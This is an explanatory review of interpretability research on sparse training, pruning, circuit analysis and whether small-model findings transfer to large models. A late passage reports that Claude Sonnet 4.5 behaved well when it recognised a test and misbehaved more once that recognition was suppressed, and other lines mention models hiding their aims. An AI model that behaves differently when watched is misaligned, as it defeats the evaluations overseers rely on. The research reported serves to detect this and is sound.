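One of the successful rules is for a weight in the string-closing circuit that makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while it is still inside a string. When rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because that token alone doesn't show whether a string is open. Allowing rules to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Some of the weights for which no rule succeeded may likewise have a simple use that the permitted rules can't express, such as one that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

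The weights into a single neuron can also have several uses. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Of these, six raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech-verb detector" describes the neuron's output but not how the neuron separates speech from thought.

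### What the dispute leaves open

The study of single weights is stronger evidence for sparse training than for the pruned circuits. It shows that many important weights in the intact models matter in simple, recognisable situations, which is rarely true of dense models. But it doesn't show what a weight contributes when it matters, or whether a circuit combines its weights as the full model does. Drori's criticism is about that last question. He says his results count against the pruning algorithm and reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

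Sparse training also lets an analyst check a circuit without pruning. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the big advantage of sparse training is certainty that the interactions between parts are sparse. The zeros are in the full model, so the analyst can list every connection into a node and see which ones a proposed circuit omits. This is practical for the string circuit but much harder for the bracket circuit, whose parts have far more connections.

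Testing a circuit on the inputs where it is most likely to fail would also help. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits from dense language models, searching for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. On Drori's second pronoun task, such a search could find the same-gender prompts without anyone having to think of them first. It would still not detect that a circuit reaches the same answers as the model by a different method.

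Drori tried measuring faithfulness by the share of a model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit contains. Every circuit he checked scored poorly, but he did not trust the measure, because the missing nodes seemed mainly to keep activations in their normal range. He proposes finding a better measure, changing the pruning method so that circuits score well on it, and repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. The finding that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller than dense models do depends on the original pruning method, and a stricter method could raise or lower the ratio.

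## Does pruning or compressing a trained network make it easier to analyse?

Pruning takes much less compute than sparse training to produce a sparse network. It permanently sets most of a trained dense network's weights to zero, often with little loss of accuracy. If pruning also made networks easier to analyse, researchers could make any public network more readable with little compute.

Pruning removes most of a network's connections after it has learned its task, whereas a model trained with sparse weights has few connections while it learns. A short period of finetuning usually follows pruning, in which the remaining weights adjust and the deleted ones stay at zero. Pruning to find a circuit is a different procedure that freezes nodes to isolate a single task.

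### Which weights to delete

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses two common rules for choosing the weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives, measured on sample images, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each unit. Suppose a unit has four weights and has to lose two:

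| Weight | Typical size of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights 0.3 and 0.1. Wanda deletes −0.5 and 0.1, and keeps 0.3 because it multiplies a large input. Both rules are designed to preserve the network's output, and neither favours connections that would be easier for a person to follow.

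### Early studies of pruned image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might leave interpretability unchanged, improve it by removing clutter, or reduce it by forcing the network to compress its concepts into fewer parameters. They pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 in rounds, deleting 20% of the remaining weights each time. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, which gave it a chance to learn new features. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained, and the network was still as accurate as the original.

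They scored 2,048 units in the last layers using *Network Dissection*, which compares the image areas where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled with a concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area. This threshold is low. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, sharing 10 is enough, because 10/190 is 5.3%.

Pruning did not increase the number of interpretable units, which stayed about the same until accuracy also began to fall. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before.

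Other studies judged pruned networks by saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. In *Less is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) ran a pre-study and two experiments with human participants. The experiments covered networks compressed 2, 4, 8 and 32 times and included 37,500 tasks. People preferred the explanations from moderately pruned networks to those from dense ones. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of the smaller classifier ResNet-18 made its saliency maps sparser and more faithful. But saliency maps can improve without the network's internal computation becoming simpler.

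### Do the remaining weights form groups?

A network would be easier to study if its neurons fell into groups that an analyst could examine one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups in the weights in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. They scored each division by its normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. A lower cut means a more modular network. For example, if there are two groups, each with a total connection weight of 10, and 2 of that goes to the other group, the cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

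Sparse networks can divide fairly cleanly by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the cut again. If the shuffled copies had an average cut of 1.0, the network in the example would be 0.6 better than chance.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared small fully connected networks, pruned to 90% sparsity, with 320 shuffled copies of each. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than all their copies, as were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one was more modular than all its copies, and five were less modular than all theirs. Pruned networks trained on random data they could not learn were no more modular than chance. Networks that memorised a smaller random dataset did become modular,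 so pruning alone was not the cause.

The 2021 results also depended on the type of network. In small convolutional networks, pruning did not increase modularity relative to the shuffled copies. But six public ImageNet classifiers were more modular than about 99 of 100 shuffled copies. These scores use only the weights, so they can't show whether the groups have separate functions.

### Comparing a pruned network at five levels

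Zhang tested whether a network with simpler-looking weights also makes decisions in a simpler way. The network, DeiT-III, is a transformer that classifies photographs by dividing them into patches and treating each patch as a token. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of its weights with the pruning method Wanda. Zhang then finetuned two versions at each sparsity level for two passes through the training data, one on the correct labels and the other by distillation, which trained it to reproduce the original DeiT-III's output probabilities.

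Finetuning can change a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned the dense network on the labels as a control. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. The networks pruned to 70% and 90% and finetuned on the labels reached 80.4% and 61.5%.

The comparison covers five levels:

- For the weights, Zhang measured the modularity gap, which is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network.
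- For single neurons and for the features of sparse autoencoders, the score is how well an activation separates one class of images from the others, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).
- For class circuits, the main measure is the share of the network's nodes that a circuit needs.
- Attribution maps rank pixels by importance. The test deletes pixels in that order and measures how much faster the network loses confidence than when pixels disappear in random order.

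| Level | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: separation of classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder features: separation of classes | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not measured |
| Class circuits: share of nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense (separate comparison) | 15.8% | 15.8% |
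| Attribution maps: advantage over random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The pruned networks in the table were finetuned on labels, and they were the only ones whose weights became clearly simpler. Even in these networks, most of the added structure lies in which weights Wanda deleted. The gap at 70% sparsity fell from 0.54 to 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept the zeros in their original places.

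### Class circuits did not get smaller

A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the network's decision about one class, such as "American alligator", while every other node stays at its average activation. Zhang found circuits for 100 classes using a learned mask like that of Gao and colleagues. Zhang trained the mask to match the network's own decisions because a search that aims for the correct labels can find rules the network doesn't use. To check this, Zhang ran a label-based search for circuits that assigned pictures of an unrelated class to the target class. The circuits did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Drori's search had similarly succeeded on a nonsense pronoun task.

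A circuit can also look smaller simply because it matches the network less well. Zhang therefore compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ adjusts agreement for chance, so 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.8 if chance alone would give 50%, but only 0.5 if chance would give 80%. For each class, Zhang found the highest κ that all the networks' circuits could reach and trimmed each circuit to that level. In the dense network, this reduced the alligator circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

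At equal fidelity, the dense network's circuits contained an average of 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes, or about 11,100. Circuits in the four Wanda-pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 extra nodes. At most 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits by 2.12 percentage points.

Pruning did not separate the circuits of different classes either. Zhang measured the core of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a network's class circuits. Relative to circuit size, this core hardly changed at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90% sparsity.

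However, the pruned circuits look about 3 times smaller at 70% sparsity and 9 times smaller at 90% when measured by their number of weights. An average class circuit contains 228 of every 1,000 weights in the dense network. Pruning to 70% sparsity leaves 300 of those 1,000 weights, and the circuit contains 24.2% of them, or 73. Pruning to 90% sparsity leaves 100, and the circuit contains 24.9% of them, or 25. The circuits have fewer weights only because the whole network does, and their share of the remaining weights rises slightly. An analyst would have fewer connections to trace but at least as many nodes to interpret.

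### How layer normalisation can create a false difference

Drori had found a loophole in layer normalisation, which can amplify the few nodes left in a circuit. Zhang also closed this loophole by making each normalisation step divide by at least the value it uses in the full network.

Removing this limit lowered the average κ of the dense network's circuits from 0.78 to 0.63, but that of the distilled 90%-sparse network's circuits only from 0.74 to 0.71. The dense network then needs more nodes to reach the same fidelity, which makes the pruned circuits look smaller by comparison. In a test on 20 classes, the distilled 90%-sparse network's circuits were 0.29 points larger than the dense network's with the limit and 2.32 points smaller without it. Neither difference was statistically clear, but the apparent direction depended on this search setting.

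The order of the training images also mattered. When the search processed all the images of the target class first, the same pruned network's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense network's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.46 points.

### What finetuning did on its own

Finetuning on labels, rather than pruning, made neurons less specific to a class. In the control, finetuning without pruning lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.773. The network pruned to 70% scored slightly higher, at 0.791. Without the control, the pruned network's drop from the original score would have looked like an effect of pruning.

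By contrast, the neuron score of the distilled 70%-sparse network fell to 0.818, below that of the original dense network. The original is a fair control because distilling the dense network into itself would leave it almost unchanged. Whether pruning seems to help or harm the neurons therefore depends on how the network is retrained afterwards. In DeiT-B, a second vision transformer that Zhang tested, pruning lowered the score even relative to a finetuned control.

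Finetuning alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons across the neuron, autoencoder and attribution measures. Pruning had the larger effect on circuits, however. In the comparison with the control, finetuning enlarged them by 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

When pixels were deleted in the order the attribution map ranked them, the 90%-sparse network scored 0.084 and the dense one 0.216. A lower score normally means a better map, because the network loses confidence sooner. But in a control that deleted pixels in random order, the sparse network scored 0.093 and the dense one 0.394. The sparse network lost confidence whichever pixels were missing, so its low score reflects fragility. The earlier findings that pruned networks have better saliency maps could have a similar cause, depending on how those studies measured faithfulness.

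Fragility could also affect the circuit results, because a fragile network may need a larger circuit to stay accurate in the test. When Zhang froze a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse networks about half, and the 90%-sparse ones almost none. Zhang repeated part of the circuit comparison on 20 classes, replacing nodes with their activations on other images instead of their averages. The distilled 70%-sparse network's circuits were still 1.09 points larger than the dense network's, but at 90% sparsity there was no clear difference. The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them.

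### Restoring the deleted weights

Each circuit has about 11,000 nodes, so it may not capture anything specific to its class. Zhang tested this by pruning DeiT-III to 70% without finetuning. For each class, Zhang then restored the original values of deleted weights between nodes in that class's circuit from the dense network. The restored weights made up an average of 3.6% of the weights in the network's main layers.

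Restoring the pruned weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning, with damage measured as the fall in the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Zhang also ran a stricter comparison after Wanda pruning, matching the restored weights by layer and by Wanda score. Restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for weights outside it. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit.

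This is good evidence that the circuits contain weights their classes depend on, but it doesn't show how those weights work together. The test also used only circuits from the dense network, so it doesn't validate the circuits Zhang found in pruned networks.

The study covers two related vision transformers, both trained on ImageNet, and tests only pruning that deletes individual weights. Deleting whole channels or attention heads would leave fewer nodes and might have a different effect. Zhang chose the 100 classes by hand and used only 20 of them for DeiT-B. The absolute circuit sizes depend on the search's penalty for keeping a node. Quadrupling it reduced the dense circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, although the pruned circuits were larger than the dense ones at every setting. A circuit with thousands of nodes would be hard to read in any of these networks.

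### Creating new units from the old weights

Pruning keeps the original units and deletes connections between them. Yan and colleagues' factorisation method splits a dense matrix into two sparse ones, which creates new units with few connections.

Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors, and also replaced single matrices in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared the results with transcoders and VPD, which require much more training. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its own hidden features at a time. VPD learns to split the weights into components and to select the ones that matter for each input. At practically equal loss, circuits made from sparse factors needed fewer edges and units to reproduce a behaviour. In GPT-2, the factors closely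 matched the original matrix after a few thousand tokens, while the other methods needed about a million.

To test whether factorising alone was responsible, Yan and colleagues also factorised the same GPT-2 matrix exactly, in two ways that left the factors dense. The resulting circuits needed more edges. But counting edges favours sparse factors, just as counting weights favours pruned networks. A unit connected to all of the matrix's 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs has 3,840 edges.

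The reduction in units relative to transcoders and VPD is therefore better evidence that the method yields simpler circuits. But all three methods replace a matrix, so these comparisons don't show that the circuits are smaller than ones built from GPT-2's original neurons.

The new units are at least partly readable. Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. However, the same matrix can be factorised in many ways. A different text sample, starting point or level of sparsity can produce different units, so an explanation based on these units isn't the only possible one.

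### Distillation and quantisation

Quantisation compresses a network by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values. Quantisation keeps every unit and every connection whose weight doesn't round to zero. So even if networks with fewer parts are easier to analyse, that gives little reason to expect quantisation to help.

Engineers can use distillation to repair a pruned network, but they also often use it to train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student has fewer parts to examine, but it could reach the same outputs by a different method, in which case explaining the student would not explain the teacher.

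Zhang's results cover only distillation as a way to repair a pruned network. After pruning to 70%, distillation kept the network's predictions much closer to the original's than finetuning on labels did, with a divergence of 0.15 instead of 0.72, but the circuits were still larger than the dense network's. A pruned network can therefore closely match the original's outputs without having simpler circuits.

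### Why do sparse training and pruning seem to disagree?

Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in language models trained with sparse weights, whereas Zhang found no reduction in pruned vision transformers. Part of the contrast arises because the 16-fold figure counts edges, while Zhang's main result counts nodes. When Zhang counted both ways, the pruned networks' circuits looked smaller only by edge count. But this difference in counting can't fully explain the benefit of sparse training, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of his three tasks.

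Layer normalisation may also contribute to the 16-fold figure, though its effect is unknown. Zhang showed that it can reverse the apparent result of a comparison between dense and pruned networks, and Drori found that correcting for it made circuits in sparse models larger.

Zhang proposes a deeper reason, that a network can organise its computation around sparse connections while it learns, whereas pruning deletes weights from a computation already organised densely. Zhang cites a consistent result from Golechha and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to be modular and found smaller class circuits, although the groups of neurons were no more specialised for particular classes. The hypothesis itself is untested, and the factorisation results complicate it, because Yan and colleagues get compact circuits from networks that learned with dense weights. New units may matter more than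 sparse weights from the start.

The models also differ greatly in sparsity. The sparsest language models keep about 1 weight in 1,000, while Zhang's sparsest networks keep 1 in 10 and lose about 20 points of accuracy. Gao and colleagues also widened their models to compensate for the missing connections and limited the activations, neither of which pruning does. Their tasks were far simpler, such as choosing a closing quotation mark rather than telling an alligator from 999 other classes. Neither study separates the effects of these differences from the effect of when the weights were set to zero. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, which would keep the architecture and task fixed.

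## Do findings from a small or sparse network hold for a large, dense one?

The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model could be informative about ordinary dense models in three ways. Dense models might use the same mechanism, which averages a signal for opening brackets over the text. They might make the mistakes we would expect from this mechanism, even if they use a different one. Or the method used to find the circuit might work on dense models too, even if it reveals something quite different there. A finding from a small model could likewise hold for a large one in some of these ways but not others.

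### The same circuit at different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the same circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open dense language models. They repeated the search at many points during training, which covered 300 billion tokens.

The researchers used four simple tasks. One, from the GPT-2 study, was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible year, so the next two digits had to be above 32. The others tested pronouns and subject-verb agreement. The nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs. For each model and task, the researchers estimated the importance of every edge between these nodes, then kept the fewest edges that preserved at least 80% of the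 model's performance.

In the name task, the main types of attention head were the same across model sizes. They included name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, and copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of a name that the text has already repeated. Name-mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of very different sizes, about when the models learned the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the overall algorithm tends to be similar at every size they examined.

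The circuit's parts carried over less well. Larger models had larger circuits, and even within one model, different heads could take over a role as training continued. An explanation such as "some heads find the right name and copy it" may therefore hold for a larger model, but researchers have to work out again which heads do this.

The same type of head can also help performance in one model and hurt it in another, so recognising the type is not enough to predict its effect. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2's performance on the name task by lowering the score of the right name, but they helped Pythia's by lowering the score of the wrong one.

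This is fairly good evidence that some mechanisms recur across sizes, but the tasks made agreement likely. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and all the models except the smallest ended up performing about equally well, so a larger model had little to gain from a more elaborate mechanism. The researchers also identified heads using measures that earlier studies had developed for known types, which made familiar components easier to recognise than ones found only in larger models. They compared algorithms in detail only for the name task, and they left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the computing power it would have required.

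### A skill that the smaller models lack

Researchers can't find the mechanism behind an ability in a model too small to have that ability. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found an example in Chinchilla, a family of dense language models from DeepMind. They gave three of the models multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, and scored each model once by the letter it ranked highest and once by the answer text it ranked highest.

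| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have had some relevant knowledge, since it did better than chance on the text of the answers, but it could not use that knowledge to pick the correct letter. The researchers checked this with artificial questions that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token. Again, only the largest model beat chance.

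Lieberum and colleagues think the skill appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text. A smaller model trained on more of them might learn the skill, but a researcher would still have to check whether it used the same mechanism.

### Using small-model methods on 70 billion parameters

Lieberum and colleagues then tried methods from small-model research on the largest Chinchilla model. It has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. They began with logit attribution, which uses the fact that a transformer's final residual stream is a sum of its components' outputs. If a component's output is f, its direct contribution to the score of every possible next token is

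W<sub>U</sub> f / RMS,

where W<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns the final activations into scores, and RMS is the number by which the last normalisation step divides. The researchers then subtracted the average contribution to the four letters. If a head adds 3 to the score of A, 1 to B and nothing to C or D, the average is 1, so its net contribution to A is 2.

This gives the direct contribution of every component without a separate run for each. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components, less than 1% of the network's total, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter. These were 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs. Activation patching confirmed that together they could recover almost all of the model's performance.

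The same methods therefore located important parts in a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small, but explaining those parts was harder. Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries, keys and values of one of these heads to three dimensions each without losing performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "the third option". But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explained only part of the head's behaviour.

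Puzzlingly, the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when the researchers patched them. This may be because later parts of the network reduce scores that are already very high, but the researchers did not test that explanation. Their analysis also covers mainly the end of the circuit, where the model turns its choice into a letter. It doesn't explain how the model determines which answer is right.

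### Mistakes that carry over

The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model averages over the text, which should make long nested lists look flat. As predicted, the sparse model makes more mistakes on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability.

The prediction is useful because anyone can test it on a dense model without examining its weights, but confirming it would be only weak evidence that dense models count brackets by averaging. A model that relied mostly on recent tokens would also lose track of the opening brackets in a long list. Putting irrelevant text before a short nested list could separate these explanations. The added text would still dilute an average over the whole text, but it wouldn't move the brackets further from the end, so a model that relied on recent tokens should be less affected.

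Gao and colleagues also found that dense and sparse models largely struggle to predict the same tokens, which they treat as preliminary evidence that the two behave somewhat alike. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict because the preceding text doesn't determine them, so this overlap is weak evidence that the two use similar mechanisms.

An online comment by KataGo's developer offers informal evidence of shared mistakes in Go, describing four independently trained programs that misjudged large circular groups. The developer expected the misjudgement to carry over between programs more reliably than the attack that exploits it. To use the weakness, an opponent must first reach a suitable position, and a program that plays to maximise its score may make this easier by ignoring more of the opponent's moves. A second network may therefore have the weakness even if the attack fails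 against it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or sparsity, so it supports only the general idea that similarly trained networks can share a flaw.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to a dense one more directly, by training bridges that convert activations between them. They start with a finished dense model and train a new sparse model alongside the bridges, with one bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that sets all but the largest values to zero.

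If d<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are the dense and sparse activations at location i, f<sub>i</sub> is the encoder and g<sub>i</sub> the decoder, the translation error is

sum over i of [error(f<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub>), s<sub>i</sub>) + error(g<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>), d<sub>i</sub>)].

Training reduces this error along with the sparse model's ordinary error in predicting the next token. The training loss also includes two terms that test whether each model can use the other's activations. For the first, the dense model runs on the text up to location i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. For the second, the computation starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both terms penalise differences between the combined model's final predictions and those of the original dense model.

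Each hybrid switches between the dense and sparse models only once. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so choosing the dense or sparse version of each would give 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but use the single-switch hybrids as an approximation.

Once the bridges work, a researcher can change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate that change into one for the dense model. Suppose a channel is 1 inside a double-quoted string and −1 inside a single-quoted one. Switching from double to single therefore changes the channel by −2. If the decoder's weights for that channel are (0.3, −0.1, 0.5), the dense model's activations change by −2 times those weights, or (−0.6, 0.2, −1.0). The real procedure also corrects for the different scales of the two models' activations, and the researcher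 can choose to apply only a fraction of the change.

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model, using a different four-layer sparse model for each. In the first, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and applied the translated change for a single quote, which steeply raised the probability of a single closing quote. In the second, the model had to end a line with a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. Changing a channel that distinguishes the two kinds of line made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

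These results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in the dense one. They don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit, because two models could represent the same fact but compute it differently. Training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the experiment is weak evidence about sparse models trained independently.

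The researchers call this work preliminary. They picked the channels by hand, and both tasks have only two possible answers. Bridges also still require training a sparse model for the dense model under study, which takes a lot of compute. To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

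### Small models first, or large models now?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to work on, and how far findings carry over matters a great deal to that dispute. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete explanation of how networks work, and its supporters often begin with small or specially trained ones. Pragmatic interpretability seeks partial understanding that solves a specific problem, preferably in a current large model. Barez and colleagues list these as two of six orientations in the field.

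The main statement of the pragmatic position is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The company's mechanistic interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that resemble the problems it expects in future ones.

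The Google DeepMind team's best example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to repair a test that had stopped working. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the DeepMind team's change of direction, uses the same example.

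Small models can't show this behaviour if they can't recognise a test. Google DeepMind also thinks toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small differ so much from the most capable models that researchers may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team doesn't rule out such projects, but wants a more convincing reason for them. It accepts that researchers have made progress on models designed to be interpretable, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

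The team became wary of measuring progress only by internal scores after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found versions that reproduced a model's activations more accurately, but this didn't show what the autoencoders were useful for. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and they mostly did not.

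Leo Gao defended the ambitious position a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he said was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment rules out little and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. Mechanistic understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects it to help most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, for example when the model may be hiding its aims.

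The Sonnet case illustrates both his point and Google DeepMind's. The direction that researchers subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as the recognition of tests, so removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened. A detailed account of the mechanism could help settle the question.

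Gao's other main argument is that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and researchers who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working. He also sees small models as steps towards larger ones, because building an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Under this plan, sparse training can be useful even if nobody ever applies it to the most capable models.

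The GPT-2 circuit for the name task contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. As evidence of progress, Gao points to sparse circuits that explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, as he partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be readable, while the GPT-2 researchers had to explain an existing one. He expects the techniques to extend to existing models, but the bridge experiments are only a first step towards that.

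Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, and proposes stricter tests of whether a circuit matches the full model. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests available, which he thinks leaves plenty of room to measure progress. A pragmatic researcher could reasonably conclude instead that complete explanations are still far away.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argued that answering a question about a network with certainty requires ruling out any hidden structure that would change the answer, and that large networks contain too much detail for a person to do this. If the aim is only a more reliable answer than before, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another commenter replied that partial methods can achieve less. If developers use a detector to decide which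 behaviour to train away, they may train the model in a way that makes the behaviour harder to detect without removing it, whereas someone who understands the cause could correct it directly.

Another criticism of the pragmatic position is that it demands results too soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important scientific discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the effects of mechanics before inventing it. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Its advice is about where an additional researcher would be most useful.

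ARC criticises the ambitious side from the opposite direction, because it thinks these researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding extremely complex ones. If the standard is full understanding, even an interpretable GPT-1 is a distant goal, since ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from December 2025, holds that both sides are right about something important but also miss something.

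Gao's research programme depends on findings from small or sparse models holding for large, dense ones. The Pythia results give some support for this on simple tasks, but the Chinchilla results show that a small model may lack the behaviour being studied. Google DeepMind's programme depends on findings from today's large models holding for future systems. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, and admits that it is hard to know which findings will transfer if they are not.

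The two sides also agree on some evidence that would count. Google DeepMind would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it demonstrably worked on an important proxy task. Researchers could run such a test with a sparse model that is bridged to a large dense one and trained only on text about deception or refusal. They could use the sparse model's circuit to predict when the dense model will deceive or refuse, then compare those predictions with the ones from simpler methods.
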